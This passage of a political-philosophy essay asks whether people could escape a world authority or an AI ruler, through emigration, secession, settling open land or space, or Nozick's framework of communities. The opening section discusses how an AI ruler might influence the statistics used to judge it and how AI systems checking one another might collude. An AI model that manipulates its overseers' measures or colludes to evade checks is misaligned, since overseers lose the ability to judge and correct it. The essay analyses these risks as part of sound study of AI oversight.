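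Three checks guard against abuse better when they fail independently. Suppose each misses a serious abuse one time in five. All three will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008) if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail together.

Rost distinguishes two reasons people might not understand an AI ruler. Its reasoning might be hidden, which better tools for examining AI systems could solve, or it might be too complex to follow even if people could see all of it. Judging the system by its results might not work either, because it might influence the statistics people used and be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measured what people cared about.

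Rost's argument is valid, but part of its conclusion is true by definition. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the ruler well enough for the usual checks to work, so checks that depend on their judgement must fail. This does not show whether a real difference in intelligence would have that effect. Rost does answer another charge of circularity, that an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail democratic standards. He shows that existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission, get mixed results under the same standards. That is a fair answer to that charge, but it does not address the problem with the definition.

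Some checks might survive. People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced, and they would know if they were hungry or if the police had taken away their neighbours. They would find it harder to detect slow or hidden harms, or to judge policies when nobody had tried the alternatives. An adviser could also be brilliant without dominating anyone if it had no control over weapons, money or communications and could not manipulate the people who controlled them. Rost suggests that several AI systems might check one another, though people would need a way to tell whether they were colluding.

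Emigration would be an especially useful check on such a ruler because it requires so little understanding. A refugee only has to know that life is better somewhere else, even if she can't follow her government's reasoning or tell which policy is at fault. In the example above, if emigration stopped the abuse half the time, independently of the other checks, the chance that the abuse would continue would fall from 20% to 10%. If people had nowhere else to go, it would stay at 20%.

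## Secession from a state and from a world government

People with no other polity to move to could try to create one by seceding from the world government. If they succeeded, everyone else would have somewhere to go too. Philosophers disagree about when a group has a right to secede. They developed their theories for a world of many states, and some give surprising results when there is only one.

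Weltman (2018), in *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, explains that a group with a right to secede can place three duties on everyone else: not to interfere while the group sets up a state, to treat the new state as they must treat any other, and not to annex it. A group without this right may still be justified in trying to leave, but the state might do nothing wrong by stopping it.

### Choice, nationality and injustice

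Choice theories give the right to secede to the majority in any territory that could govern itself, whether or not the state has treated that territory badly. Beran based his version on consent. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, summarises it as the view that political borders are just only if they reflect people's willingness to live together.

Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consent. He thinks that if each person could withdraw at will, states would have gaps in their territory and could not keep the peace. States may therefore rule people who have not consented, but only because of the work they do, such as protecting rights. If a region could do this work for itself, and the rest of the state could manage without the region, the state has no good reason to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia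 of Philosophy's *Secession* reports that he compares the state to parents, who lose their authority when their child grows up, however good they have been. Wellman is not enthusiastic about breaking up states, and he compares the right to secede with the right to no-fault divorce, which a person can defend while thinking that too many couples divorce.

Critics worry that rich regions would leave to avoid supporting poor ones. Wellman replies that a wealthy spouse may also divorce a poorer one but must keep paying support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a court can make a former spouse pay, but nobody can reliably make an independent state do so. A world government could set terms before a region left, but it would have the same difficulty enforcing them afterwards.

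National theories hold that the right to secede belongs to particular peoples. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argued in 1990 that it belongs to "encompassing groups", such as nations, whose culture shapes much of their members' lives. David Miller argues more cautiously that nations have a strong claim to independence, partly because he thinks people share their wealth more willingly with fellow nationals. John Stuart Mill had argued that democracy itself needs a shared national feeling, although Canada and Belgium are evidence against him. A practical objection is that nations live mixed together and often claim the same land, so promising each one a state might encourage ethnic cleansing.

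Remedial theories treat secession as a last resort, like revolution. Buchanan would allow a group to secede without the state's agreement in three circumstances:

- The state violates basic human rights on a large scale.
- It annexed the group's territory unjustly, as the Soviet Union did with the Baltic states.
- It persistently breaks an agreement that gave the group self-government.

Buchanan argues that this rule would give states an incentive to behave justly, because they could secure their borders by doing so. A more permissive rule might tempt them to suppress minorities before those minorities could organise.

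The encyclopedia entry suggests that remedial theories are more plausible when secession is dangerous and choice theories when it is safe. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and requiring the Norwegians to prove that Sweden had oppressed them would have been unreasonable. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off an ethnic war, and requiring a grave injustice first makes more sense in such cases. This compromise is reasonable, but it makes a group's right to secede depend partly on how violently other people would react.

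### Minorities within the seceding region

A region that votes to leave contains people who voted to stay. If a majority may leave a state simply because it wants to, it is hard to see why a town should not be allowed to leave the region, or a street to leave the town. Abraham Lincoln made this regress objection in his first inaugural address in 1861, when he warned the seceding Southern states that parts of their new confederacy might secede in turn. The western counties of Virginia soon broke away from the Confederate state and joined the Union as West Virginia in 1863.

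Beran accepted the regress and would let groups inside a seceding region vote on their own future by the same rule. He also thought a state could refuse secession to a group that denied this right to its own minorities.

Letting districts vote separately is attractive because it can leave fewer people in a state they did not choose. Suppose that 60 of a region's 100 people want to leave and 40 want to stay. If the whole region leaves, those 40 end up in a state they did not choose. If 30 of them live in one district with 10 people who want to leave, and that district votes to stay, the number falls to 20, made up of the 10 leavers in the district and the 10 stayers elsewhere. Separate votes help only if the minority is concentrated in particular districts. If every district were split 60 to 40 in favor of leaving, they would all leave, and the result would be the same as with a single vote.

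In a different reply, Wellman and his co-author Andrew Altman say the regress would stop early because very small units could not perform the functions of a state. Angell and Huseby (2023), in *Secession and Political Capacity*, disagree because the ability to protect people's rights depends more on resources than on size. Monaco, for example, is tiny and provides for its people very well. Aran, a Pyrenean valley of about 10,000 people with its own language, opposes Catalan independence. If Catalonia left Spain, Aran might be able to leave Catalonia by sharing schools and hospitals with its neighbours.

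Angell and Huseby's most extreme case is a hermit in the woods. She has already been educated, she may refuse medical treatment, and she can feed herself, so she meets Altman and Wellman's conditions for a state of one. If she can leave whenever she likes, Altman and Wellman's theory becomes a consent theory, which they wanted to avoid. Angell and Huseby are willing to accept this result, provided that those who leave take no more than an equal share of resources.

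The hermit is a less convincing example than Monaco. If a fire on her land spread to her neighbour's, no common court could decide who should pay, and Kant's argument for living under law was largely about such disputes. But Altman and Wellman cannot rely on this argument in the case of Aran, which could run courts and make treaties.

Defenders of national theories reply that only nations have the right to secede and that many would not use it. This limit excludes streets and hermits, but not nations that live inside other nations. Remedial theories come closest to stopping the regress, since a town would have to show that the new state had seriously wronged it. However, they give no right to leave to people who are treated well but always outvoted.

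### When there is no third state

Under a world government, the only party that a seceding region could hold to the duties on Weltman's list would be the government it was leaving. That government would have duties not to interfere with the new state and not to annex it. The duty to treat the new state like any other would have no clear meaning, because there would be no other states to compare it with.

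Outside states have often decided whether a secession succeeded. In 1971, India sheltered millions of refugees from East Pakistan and then sent its army to help the region become Bangladesh. Biafra declared independence from Nigeria in 1967, but only a handful of states recognized it, and it surrendered in 1970.

Other states can also influence how a new state behaves. The encyclopedia entry suggests that they might recognise it only if it credibly assured them that it would protect its minorities. New states have good reason to comply, since recognition brings trade, loans and a part in making international law. A world government could set the same condition, but it would have an interest in finding that the seceding region had failed to meet it, and no neutral party could arbitrate.

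The first secession from a world government would be much harder than the second, because once one region was independent, it could recognise the next one to secede, take in its refugees and offer to mediate.

Wellman's theory would let a region secede only if the world government could still do its work afterward. The government could probably run roads and schools without any particular region. If its job included preventing arms races, however, it might fail as soon as one capable region escaped its control. Dangerous technology is therefore an important ground for refusing secession, and on this theory a world government would have a stronger claim to universal control over weapons than over most other matters. It could not refuse secession on the ground that a region was too weak to defend itself. Angell and Huseby point out that, for Altman and Wellman, a group does not lose its right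 to secede just because a stronger power would unjustly attack it.

National theories call into question world government itself. If Mill was right that democracy needs a shared national feeling, then, since humanity is not a nation, a democratic world government might fail even if no region wanted to leave. Miller's argument about sharing wealth raises a similar doubt about a worldwide welfare state.

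Under remedial theories, a region would have no right to leave a world government that treated it justly, even if nearly everyone there wanted independence. Victims of injustice, however, would meet the condition that secession be a last resort sooner than they would in a world of many states. A persecuted minority can sometimes emigrate to another state, but under a world government secession might be its only escape. If the world government had begun by conquest, every state it had absorbed could claim to have been unjustly annexed. Buchanan recognises that his theory needs some limit on how old such claims can be. The theory would also need a judge to rule on them, and the only courts available would belong to the world government, the accused party.

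If a high risk of war cancels a group's right to secede, a world government could cancel that right by threatening to start a war. Angell and Huseby describe a similar case, in which a state blocks a secession by threatening to poison its own people's water, so that the part left behind could not function. The sensible response is to ignore harms that the authority would cause wrongly, but this requires knowing whether the authority may use force to keep the region, which is what the two sides disagree about.

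On Weltman's own theory, a group has a right to secede only if secession would make the world better from a cosmopolitan point of view. Under a world government with no states outside it, a new state would give people everywhere a possible refuge and a government to compare with their own. These benefits would count in favour of secession even if the region's own people gained little. The danger of renewed war, which everyone would also face, would count against it.

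### Emigration and secession compared

International law gives individuals a very broad right to emigrate but groups only a narrow right to secede. In *The Right of Exit*, Sam illustrates the contrast with a group of Texans, led by oil tycoons, who reject a new president's taxes and renounce their membership of the United States. The law requires the country to let them go if they leave without claiming any land, but allows it to refuse if they claim even an inch of Texas. Sam thinks this makes very little moral sense.

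In *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, Sam argues that the usual reasons for limiting secession also apply to emigration. Both can let people escape duties to poorer compatriots or avoid repaying what the state spent on their education, and the threat of either can give a minority more influence than its votes would. Limits on either could also encourage good government, if only states that respected human rights were allowed to impose them. Sam would let such states tax their emigrants' worldwide income to recover serious losses, and restrict emigration only if taxation failed.

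The most obvious difference is that secession takes land. Sam replies that skilled workers and capital are often worth more than land, and that a state which keeps its territory but loses its people has much less to govern. He also doubts that movement makes the difference. Suppose two groups seceded and then exchanged territories. They would have moved, as emigrants do, but their secession would be no more acceptable.

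Sam accepts one difference between emigration and secession, which is that emigrants usually leave to join other people, while secessionists usually only separate from others. He concludes that the right to emigrate should be moderately broader than the right to secede.

Another difference, suggested by the regress objection, is that an emigrant changes only her own government, while secession changes the government of everyone in the region, including those who voted against it. This justifies a stricter rule for secession even if the land is worthless.

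Sam's one difference would matter less under a world government. People could join almost anyone they liked by moving within it, but they could leave its authority only by seceding.

### Written rights to leave

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a constitution should not include a right to secede. He thinks minorities who could leave would threaten to do so whenever they were outvoted, instead of trying to persuade the majority. Buchanan replies that requiring super-majorities and waiting periods can make the threat harder to use without abolishing the right. He adds that states may refuse to join a new union unless they can leave it, which would be important if a world government had to form by treaty. Wellman is less worried by the threats, since he thinks existing democracies would improve if minorities had more leverage.

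Written rights to secede differ in who makes the final decision, which in the Soviet Union was the central government. Successive Soviet constitutions gave the union republics a right to secede, but for decades no law set out a procedure, and people who campaigned for independence risked prison. In April 1990, a few weeks after Lithuania declared independence, the Soviet parliament passed a law on secession. A republic needed the support of two-thirds of all its eligible voters, then a transition period of up to five years, and finally confirmation from the union's Congress of People's Deputies. The law also extended the choice to smaller units by letting autonomous areas inside a departing republic vote separately to stay in the union.

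Lithuania ignored this procedure. Moscow imposed an economic blockade, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius. The central government recognised the independence of the three Baltic republics that September, after a failed coup had weakened it, and the union dissolved in December. No republic completed the legal procedure. The written right to secede probably gave the republics a useful argument, but they left because the central government could no longer hold them. They also had foreign support, including from the United States, which had never recognised the annexation of the Baltic states.

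Article 39 of Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to secede. Two-thirds of the group's legislative council must first vote for secession. The federal government must then hold a referendum within three years, and a simple majority decides the result. No group has left this way. Eritrea's fighters had already won a thirty-year war when it voted for independence in 1993, before the constitution existed. The war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 began and ended without a vote under Article 39. Relying on the federal government to organise the referendum is a serious weakness if that government is the group's enemy.

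Canada's constitution has no secession clause. In the Quebec Secession Reference of 1998, its Supreme Court ruled that Quebec could not leave unilaterally, but that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. The court did not say how large a clear majority must be, or what would happen if the talks failed. Quebec had narrowly rejected sovereignty in 1995 and has not voted on it since. Days before that vote, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own referendum, in which about 96% opposed leaving Canada with the province. The court recognised that negotiators would have to consider the interests of indigenous peoples and might have to discuss borders.

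The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis lets Nevis, the smaller island, secede if two-thirds of its own elected legislators and two-thirds of the voters in a referendum agree. Nevis has roughly as many people as Aran. In August 1998 about 62% voted to leave, short of the required two-thirds, so Nevis stayed. The process was peaceful, but a choice theorist who thinks a simple majority is enough would say that the threshold denied the majority their right to secede.

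Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union also lets a member state decide for itself whether to leave, according to its own constitution. The state then gives notice. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is no agreement, two years after the notice, unless the state and all the other members agree to extend the deadline. In the United Kingdom, 52% of voters chose to leave in June 2016. The government gave notice in March 2017, and the country left in January 2020, after three extensions.

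The other EU members could make leaving expensive for Britain but could not prevent it, because its membership would end automatically at the deadline. They also had no common army to stop Britain, which had kept its own armed forces, courts and tax system. Scotland had voted 62% to remain in the EU but had to leave with the rest of the United Kingdom. In 2022, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold an independence referendum without London's agreement. Scotland therefore had a weaker right to leave the United Kingdom than the United Kingdom had to leave the EU.

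### From the League to a world federation

The Covenant of the League of Nations allowed a member to withdraw after two years' notice if it had fulfilled its international obligations. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933, and Italy in 1937. The clause let these states leave the body that was supposed to restrain their aggression, although membership had not stopped Japan from invading Manchuria.

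The United Nations Charter contains an article on expulsion but none on withdrawal. In an outline comparing the Charter with the Covenant of the League of Nations, Dorn labels the Covenant's first article "Membership and Withdrawal" and the matching chapter of the Charter "Membership". Delegates at the San Francisco conference in 1945 deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. They agreed that members had a duty to keep cooperating, but that the organisation would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave. The Soviet Union regarded withdrawal as part of a state's sovereignty. In January 1965, Indonesia announced that it was leaving. It returned in September 1966, and the United Nations treated its absence as a pause in cooperation.

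Some planners of world government wanted a much tighter union. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948), often called the Chicago draft, proposed a Federal Republic of the World that would be "indivisible and one". It gives the world government the final decision on changing borders and forming new states. Some countries could choose their region within the republic, and Britain, for example, could join either Europe or the United States, but the draft has no withdrawal clause.

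A region that wanted to leave lawfully would need a constitutional amendment, which would require two-thirds majorities in the legislative Council, the Grand Tribunal and the elected Federal Convention. The Convention would consider amendments only once every nine years. If an emergency endangered the republic's unity, two-thirds majorities of the Council and Tribunal could suspend freedom of speech, assembly and travel for six months at a time. Seven voting Guardians would control the armed forces. A Guardian would have to step down if his home region was in revolt, or if most of the others thought it was about to revolt, unless they unanimously kept him.

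In return, the draft offers minorities considerable voice. An elected Tribune of the People would defend their rights in court, and a House of Nationalities and States would protect local institutions. Hutchins and colleagues also promise safeguards for the "self-determination of minorities and dissenters", which in an indivisible republic would have to mean autonomy short of independence. They do not explain directly why nobody may leave, but in their preamble they blame war on "the competitive anarchy of the national states", and secession could restore that anarchy.

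The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had a narrower aim. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta describes their 1958 book *World Peace through World Law* as a minimal plan of world government that would amend the UN Charter to abolish war but not take on all of humanity's other problems. Every country would disband its armed forces over ten years, leaving only a World Peace Force with weapons. Clark and Sohn wanted almost the whole world to accept permanent membership before the plan took effect. Disarmament gives them a stronger reason to refuse withdrawal than the League had, since a state that left and built even a few missiles could threaten neighbours who had given up theirs.

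A region with a grievance could seek a hearing from a new World Equity Tribunal. Baratta explains that the tribunal's recommendations would become binding if four-fifths of the General Assembly accepted them. That might help a group with broad sympathy abroad but would do little for an unpopular one.

Other federalists disagreed about withdrawal. One group's proposals for turning the United Nations into a federation would have given member states no right to secede, while another draft constitution let an assembly vote on the conditions of a member's departure. The argument from disarmament does not settle this dispute, because it supports a ban on rearming but not necessarily a ban on leaving. Inspectors could look for missiles in a region that had its own laws, taxes and courts and sent nobody to the world parliament. But if the region could not refuse the inspectors, it would still be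 under the common authority on weapons.

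## Open land, the sea and space as places to go

Unlike a region that secedes, people who settled an empty forest, the open sea or another planet would take no land from a government. Such places might therefore give people somewhere to go when a world authority governed everywhere else. Locke thought people could begin again in vacant places. Some people could do so for much of history, and historical records show how this limited rulers and how rulers responded.

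### Places to run to

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro (1970) tried to explain why states arose in some farming regions and not in others. He thought war created them, but only where the losers had nowhere to flee. In the Amazon basin, villages usually stood at least ten miles apart in forest. A village that lost a war could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. The winners could not stop it from leaving, so they rarely tried to rule it or collect tribute.

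On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in 78 short, narrow valleys, with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on either side. Once the farmers had filled the good land, villages fought over it, and the losers who stayed had to submit and pay tribute. Winning villages grew into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms, until the Incas ruled all of Peru. Carneiro admitted that he had inferred much of this sequence.

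Open land nearby protects people only if they can reach it and live nearly as well there. Some chiefs on the banks of the Amazon ruled many villages, even though there was endless forest behind them. Carneiro argues that the river land was so much richer than the forest that people defeated in war preferred to submit rather than leave. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages in the middle of the territory could not easily move because other villages surrounded them, and headmen there were stronger than those at the edges.

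*Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State* disputes Carneiro's assumption that every community wanted to conquer its neighbours. Its comparison of many societies suggests that wars of conquest were very rare among independent communities. If so, Amazonian villages may have stayed free partly because nobody wanted to rule them. Gibson (2012), in *Carneiro's Social Circumscription Theory*, judges that being hemmed in by neighbours was necessary but not sufficient for states to form.

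The political scientist Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, argued that people kept using open land to avoid states long after states had formed. He wrote about Zomia, the highlands that run from Vietnam to north-eastern India. The valley kingdoms below lived on rice, which ripens at a predictable time in fields that officials can measure. People escaping taxes, conscription or slavery moved uphill, where they grew scattered root crops that tax collectors could hardly find. *Zomia, Land Without State* (Delalande, 2013) reports Scott's view that the hills were a refuge for two thousand years. Scott thought this ended in the mid-twentieth century, when governments gained all-weather roads, telephones and aircraft.

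The historian Victor Lieberman replied that Scott had exaggerated how far hill societies were a reaction to the valley states. A review in Connections points out that hill people sometimes chose to move down to the valleys, and that the hills were a place to raid for slaves as well as a refuge. These are good reasons to doubt that most hill people were fugitives. They do less to challenge Scott's account of how the refuge closed, which is that by 1960 governments could reach the hills.

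### Free land and bound peasants

Open land can also make rulers more determined to hold on to people. The economist Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, asked why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was fighting long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates for peasants to work. But its conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better land, and peasants left central Russia to farm it. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

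Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land and needs 40 to survive. A landowner must offer the family nearly 100 sacks to work for him, so he gains almost nothing. If the law ties the family to his estate, he can take 60. If the country fills up and landless families will work for 45 sacks, he keeps 55 without tying them to the estate, and tying them would gain him only 5 more per family.

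Domar conceded that his theory does not predict which of the three will be missing. In the American North, plentiful land produced family farms and few idle landowners. In England, the Black Death left far more land for each survivor, but serfdom did not return. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) reports that most economic historians have rejected his theory because of such differences between countries. Plentiful land also gives serfs more places to run to, which can weaken their lords.

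Klein and colleagues compared villages within Bohemia, using records from 1757, to hold laws and politics constant. Villages with more land per worker owed their lords more forced labour, though the effect was not huge. Bohemian serfs needed their lord's permission even to move to another village on the same estate, so they could rarely use land elsewhere as an escape.

Open land therefore helps people if their ruler cannot keep them from reaching it. If he can, the land may give him a reason to stop them from leaving. A world authority whose machines did most of the work would have little need to keep workers in place, but it might have other reasons to prevent people from leaving.

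### Claims that follow the settlers

Settlers may remain subjects of the state they left. Hume expected their prince to go on claiming them and thought most people would find the claim normal. Britain claimed its American colonists as subjects until they won a war against it with French help.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies a similar rule beyond the Earth. The state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and everyone aboard, even after it lands on the Moon or another planet. Those places look like Locke's vacant places in one respect, because no state may claim territory there. States must also authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space. In 2020, SpaceX's terms of service for its Starlink internet network described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority, but a company cannot cancel its government's obligations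 in this way. If a world authority kept the treaty's rule, it would hold the only register, so every settler would still be its subject after leaving Earth.

Seasteads, which are permanent floating settlements, remain within the reach of states. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Farther out, a ship normally sails under some state's flag, and warships may board a ship without one. In 2019, an American man and his Thai partner were living in a floating cabin a little more than 12 nautical miles off Phuket. Thailand accused them of threatening its sovereignty, a charge that can carry the death penalty. They fled, and the navy removed the cabin. A world authority would control every coast and every navy, so a seastead could last only as long as the authority tolerated it.

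### When someone else controls the air

Space is much harder to police than the sea, but also much harder to live in. The astrobiologist Cockell (2015), in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, distinguishes external tyranny, which outsiders impose on a group, from internal tyranny, which develops inside it. Settlers might escape their old rulers and find that their new ones had more power over them. Mars has no breathable air, liquid water or food to gather. A fugitive in the hills of Zomia could grow root crops, but a settler on Mars who quarrelled with the people running the air supply could not survive outside and would need a spacecraft to go anywhere else.

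Settlers would also find it hard to tell necessary rules from oppressive ones. Cockell suggests that people who did not understand which laws kept them alive might think they were living under a despotism. They would be just as likely to mistake oppressive rules for necessary ones, since rulers could describe any order as a safety measure.

The novelist Stephen Baxter discusses this problem in a chapter of the book Cockell edited. In Tom Godwin's story "The Cold Equations" (1954), a girl stows away on a small spacecraft that has too little fuel to carry her, so she has to go out of the airlock. The critic Paul Kincaid objected that people caused her death, not the laws of nature. Baxter agrees that the system was badly designed, since only a sign on a door kept stowaways out. The vacuum outside limits what anyone can safely do, but people still have to decide who should give the orders and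 how much fuel a ship should carry.

Settlers could write rights into law, but Cockell warns in an earlier article, *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, that they would need so many legal safeguards that these might themselves become a form of despotism. Separate air plants under separate control would probably protect the settlers better, if they had the resources to build more than one. A very large settlement might also feel less oppressive. Cockell points out that most people on Earth already depend on organised supplies of food and water.

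### Reasons to forbid settlement

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that humanity should give up plans to settle space, at least for the next few centuries. Colonies might fight Earth or each other and could use asteroids as weapons. According to *Dark Skies Book Review*, he also predicts that colonies would be more despotic than Earth.

Gibbon thought foreign rivals made rulers more careful, but Deudney thinks a world government without enemies could remain limited because it would not need to concentrate military power. If independent colonies threatened it, it might arm itself and become repressive. On this view, colonies that gave some people a refuge could make life worse for everyone still on Earth.

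Governments often become harsher when they feel threatened, but a world government without rivals might still keep its forces to use against rebels. It would need some force to prevent secession. In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Crawford answers Deudney by proposing federal institutions for Earth and eventually for the planets. These might reduce the danger of war, but a colony inside the federation would be under the common authority, so moving there would only be internal exit.

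The economist Robin Hanson expects a world government to have its own reasons to stop space settlers. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines one that limits economic competition, population growth and changes in human values. Independent colonies could undo these controls by growing without limit, adopting values that people on Earth found alien or driving Earth's industries out of business. Their independence would also lower the status of Earth's rulers.

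Hanson thinks such a government would either keep colonies under tight control or ban them. Control would be very difficult because distant colonists could not wait for Earth's approval, and one group that broke free could outgrow all the obedient ones. If each of 3,000 colonies had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking free, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 95%. A ban on interstellar settlement might therefore look safer.

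In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson calls a stable, restrictive world government the biggest obstacle to humanity's spread to other stars. He wants people to go, but admits that people on Earth might later have to fight the colonists' strange and powerful descendants for control of the planet. Even a well-meaning government therefore has a serious reason to ban interstellar colonization.

His prediction depends on governments continuing to grow in size and reach, which they may not do, and on a ban lasting for a very long time. The arithmetic about colonies applies here too, since a ban with even a small chance of lapsing each century would probably lapse eventually. But for people who wanted to leave now, a ban of two hundred years would be as bad as a permanent one.

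### Distance and delay

A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Cockell compares the isolation of space colonies to life before the telegraph. European governments then ruled colonies by letters that took weeks or months, so a delay of minutes would not make Mars independent. Travel time matters more, because troops would need several months to get there. However, an authority that already had a garrison on Mars, or controlled its spare parts, might not have to send any.

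Distance would protect settlers much better between the stars. Suppose a colony ten light-years away rebels. News would reach Earth ten years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another hundred years to arrive, so the rebels would have 110 years to prepare.

Fugitives could also try to stay ahead of their pursuers. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) argues that competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions to claim as much as possible. If fugitives leave at 50% of the speed of light and pursuers follow 50 years later at 60%, the pursuers catch them in year 300. But if the fugitives stop at a star 100 light-years away, they arrive in year 200 and the pursuers arrive about 17 years later. To settle safely, fugitives would have to hide, defend themselves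 or travel fast enough to keep a long lead.

An authority could avoid having to chase settlers by sending an enforcer with them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that the colonists could never overpower. This "nightwatchman" would stop them from seizing other people's resources, building anything that could destroy the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop them from launching further probes without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

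Under this plan, people could travel for thousands of years and still be within reach of the common authority. Forethought acknowledges that the plan could lock in bad rules, and that a flaw shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only a narrow code. It also suggests that the machines might switch themselves off once galaxies had moved too far apart to affect one another. Each galaxy would then be independent, but its people could not reach any other.

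### Who could go

People could walk into the hills of Zomia but would need a place on a spacecraft to reach Mars. In 2016, Elon Musk set a target price of about $200,000 for the journey. Someone living on ten dollars a day would have to save every cent for about 55 years to pay for it. Hume's poor artisan would be even less able to leave for Mars than for France. Even a million emigrants a year would equal less than 1% of annual births.

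Very few people could move to space, so the option of leaving would be almost no evidence of whether everyone else consented to the authority. Losing those few would also do little to restrain it, unless they had rare skills or might found a rival. Space could still be a refuge for those who left, provided their new home was decently governed and could survive without supplies from Earth.

Those who stayed behind might benefit indirectly. A free settlement on Mars could show them another way to live, broadcast news that their rulers wanted to suppress and perhaps take in a few dissidents. But a settlement close enough to do this would also be close enough for the authority to blockade or invade. A colony around a distant star would be much safer, but its news would take years to arrive, and any help it sent might not arrive within the lifetimes of the people who had asked for it.

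## Many self-governing communities under one common authority

A common authority that nobody could escape might still let people choose among many communities, each with its own laws. People would then have internal exit, meaning they could move between communities but not leave the common authority. Several writers have designed such worlds, mostly so that people with different ideas of a good life could live side by side. Their designs differ widely in how much power the central authority keeps.

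### Nozick's imagined worlds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that only a minimal state is legitimate, meaning one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. In the last chapter he tried to show that such a state would also be something to hope for, because people could build whatever communities they liked inside it. He began with a thought experiment:

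1. You imagine a world you would like to live in, along with its inhabitants, and it comes into existence.
2. Every rational inhabitant has the same power. Anyone who would prefer another world can imagine it and move there.
3. Your world continues without the people who have left, and you may abandon it too.
4. The process repeats in the new worlds. It stops, if it ever does, at worlds where everyone chooses to stay.

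Nozick calls a world an association if all its rational inhabitants may leave for any other association they can imagine. If some of them may not, he calls it an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another that she would rather live in and thinks would last.

In Nozick's model, a tyrant could not keep a stable association, because his subjects could all move to a world containing everyone except him. By the same reasoning, an association is unstable if it contains any smaller group whose members would each do better in an association of their own. Nozick says that such a group would secede, and nobody in the model has to give up land when it does.

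Nozick forbids people to imagine others in a way that they know will make those others want to stay. Without this rule, a tyrant could imagine subjects whose greatest wish was to be his slaves, and they would never leave. A real authority that raised children to adore it would be doing the same thing. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that stability in Nozick's sense takes no account of where people's wishes came from. A real community could become stable because its rulers had brainwashed or killed the discontented.

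### Why a second offer matters

Nozick argues that associations would compete for members and so offer them good terms. For example, Ada and Ben each run a farming community, and Clara, who digs wells, is looking for one to join. By herself she could grow 10 sacks of grain a year. Her wells would add 60 sacks to the harvest in Ada's community and 50 in Ben's.

If Ada's community were the only one, Ada could offer Clara 11 sacks and keep the other 49, and Clara would accept because 11 is better than 10. But Ben would gain from any bargain that gave Clara fewer than 50 sacks, so with Ben bidding too, Ada has to offer at least 50. Clara gets much more, even though she still joins Ada and Ada is no more generous.

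If a third community also stood to gain 60 sacks, the bidding would push Clara's share up to 60, which is everything she adds. In Nozick's model there is always another bidder, because Clara can imagine as many communities as she likes. Nozick concludes that everyone in a stable association receives the full value of what they contribute, unless all the members prefer some other rule, such as equal shares.

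With only two real communities, Clara's position is less secure. Ada and Ben might agree that neither will offer more than 15 sacks, or Ben might refuse to admit her. And if a machine could dig wells for free, she would add nothing to either harvest, and neither would bid for her.

### From the model to the framework

Nozick replaces the imagined worlds of his model with communities in the actual world. People may found a community, join one that will admit them, try to change it, or leave. He calls this arrangement the framework and considers it equivalent to the minimal state. He admits that it falls well short of the model, because people cannot create the neighbours they want, communities interfere with each other, moving is expensive, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

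Nozick wants many communities mainly because people differ. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He would rather let communities try different ways of living and let people abandon the ones that work badly.

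A community could be much stricter than the state. It could ban books, or require its members to share everything, as a kibbutz might. Nozick accepts that such strictness is harder to defend when a community changes after someone has spent much of her life there. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America excused the practices of czarist Russia. As a remedy, he proposes that people joining a community insist on a contract that promises compensation if the community changes, but nobody born there could have negotiated one.

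The framework needs a central authority to stop communities from seizing people or property, settle disputes that they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Someone would also have to make sure that children learned what other communities existed. Controlling an authority strong enough to do all this is the most important part of the design when no one can move beyond its reach, but Nozick does not explain how people would do it. He writes that he has "nothing special to add" to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

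### Two archipelagos

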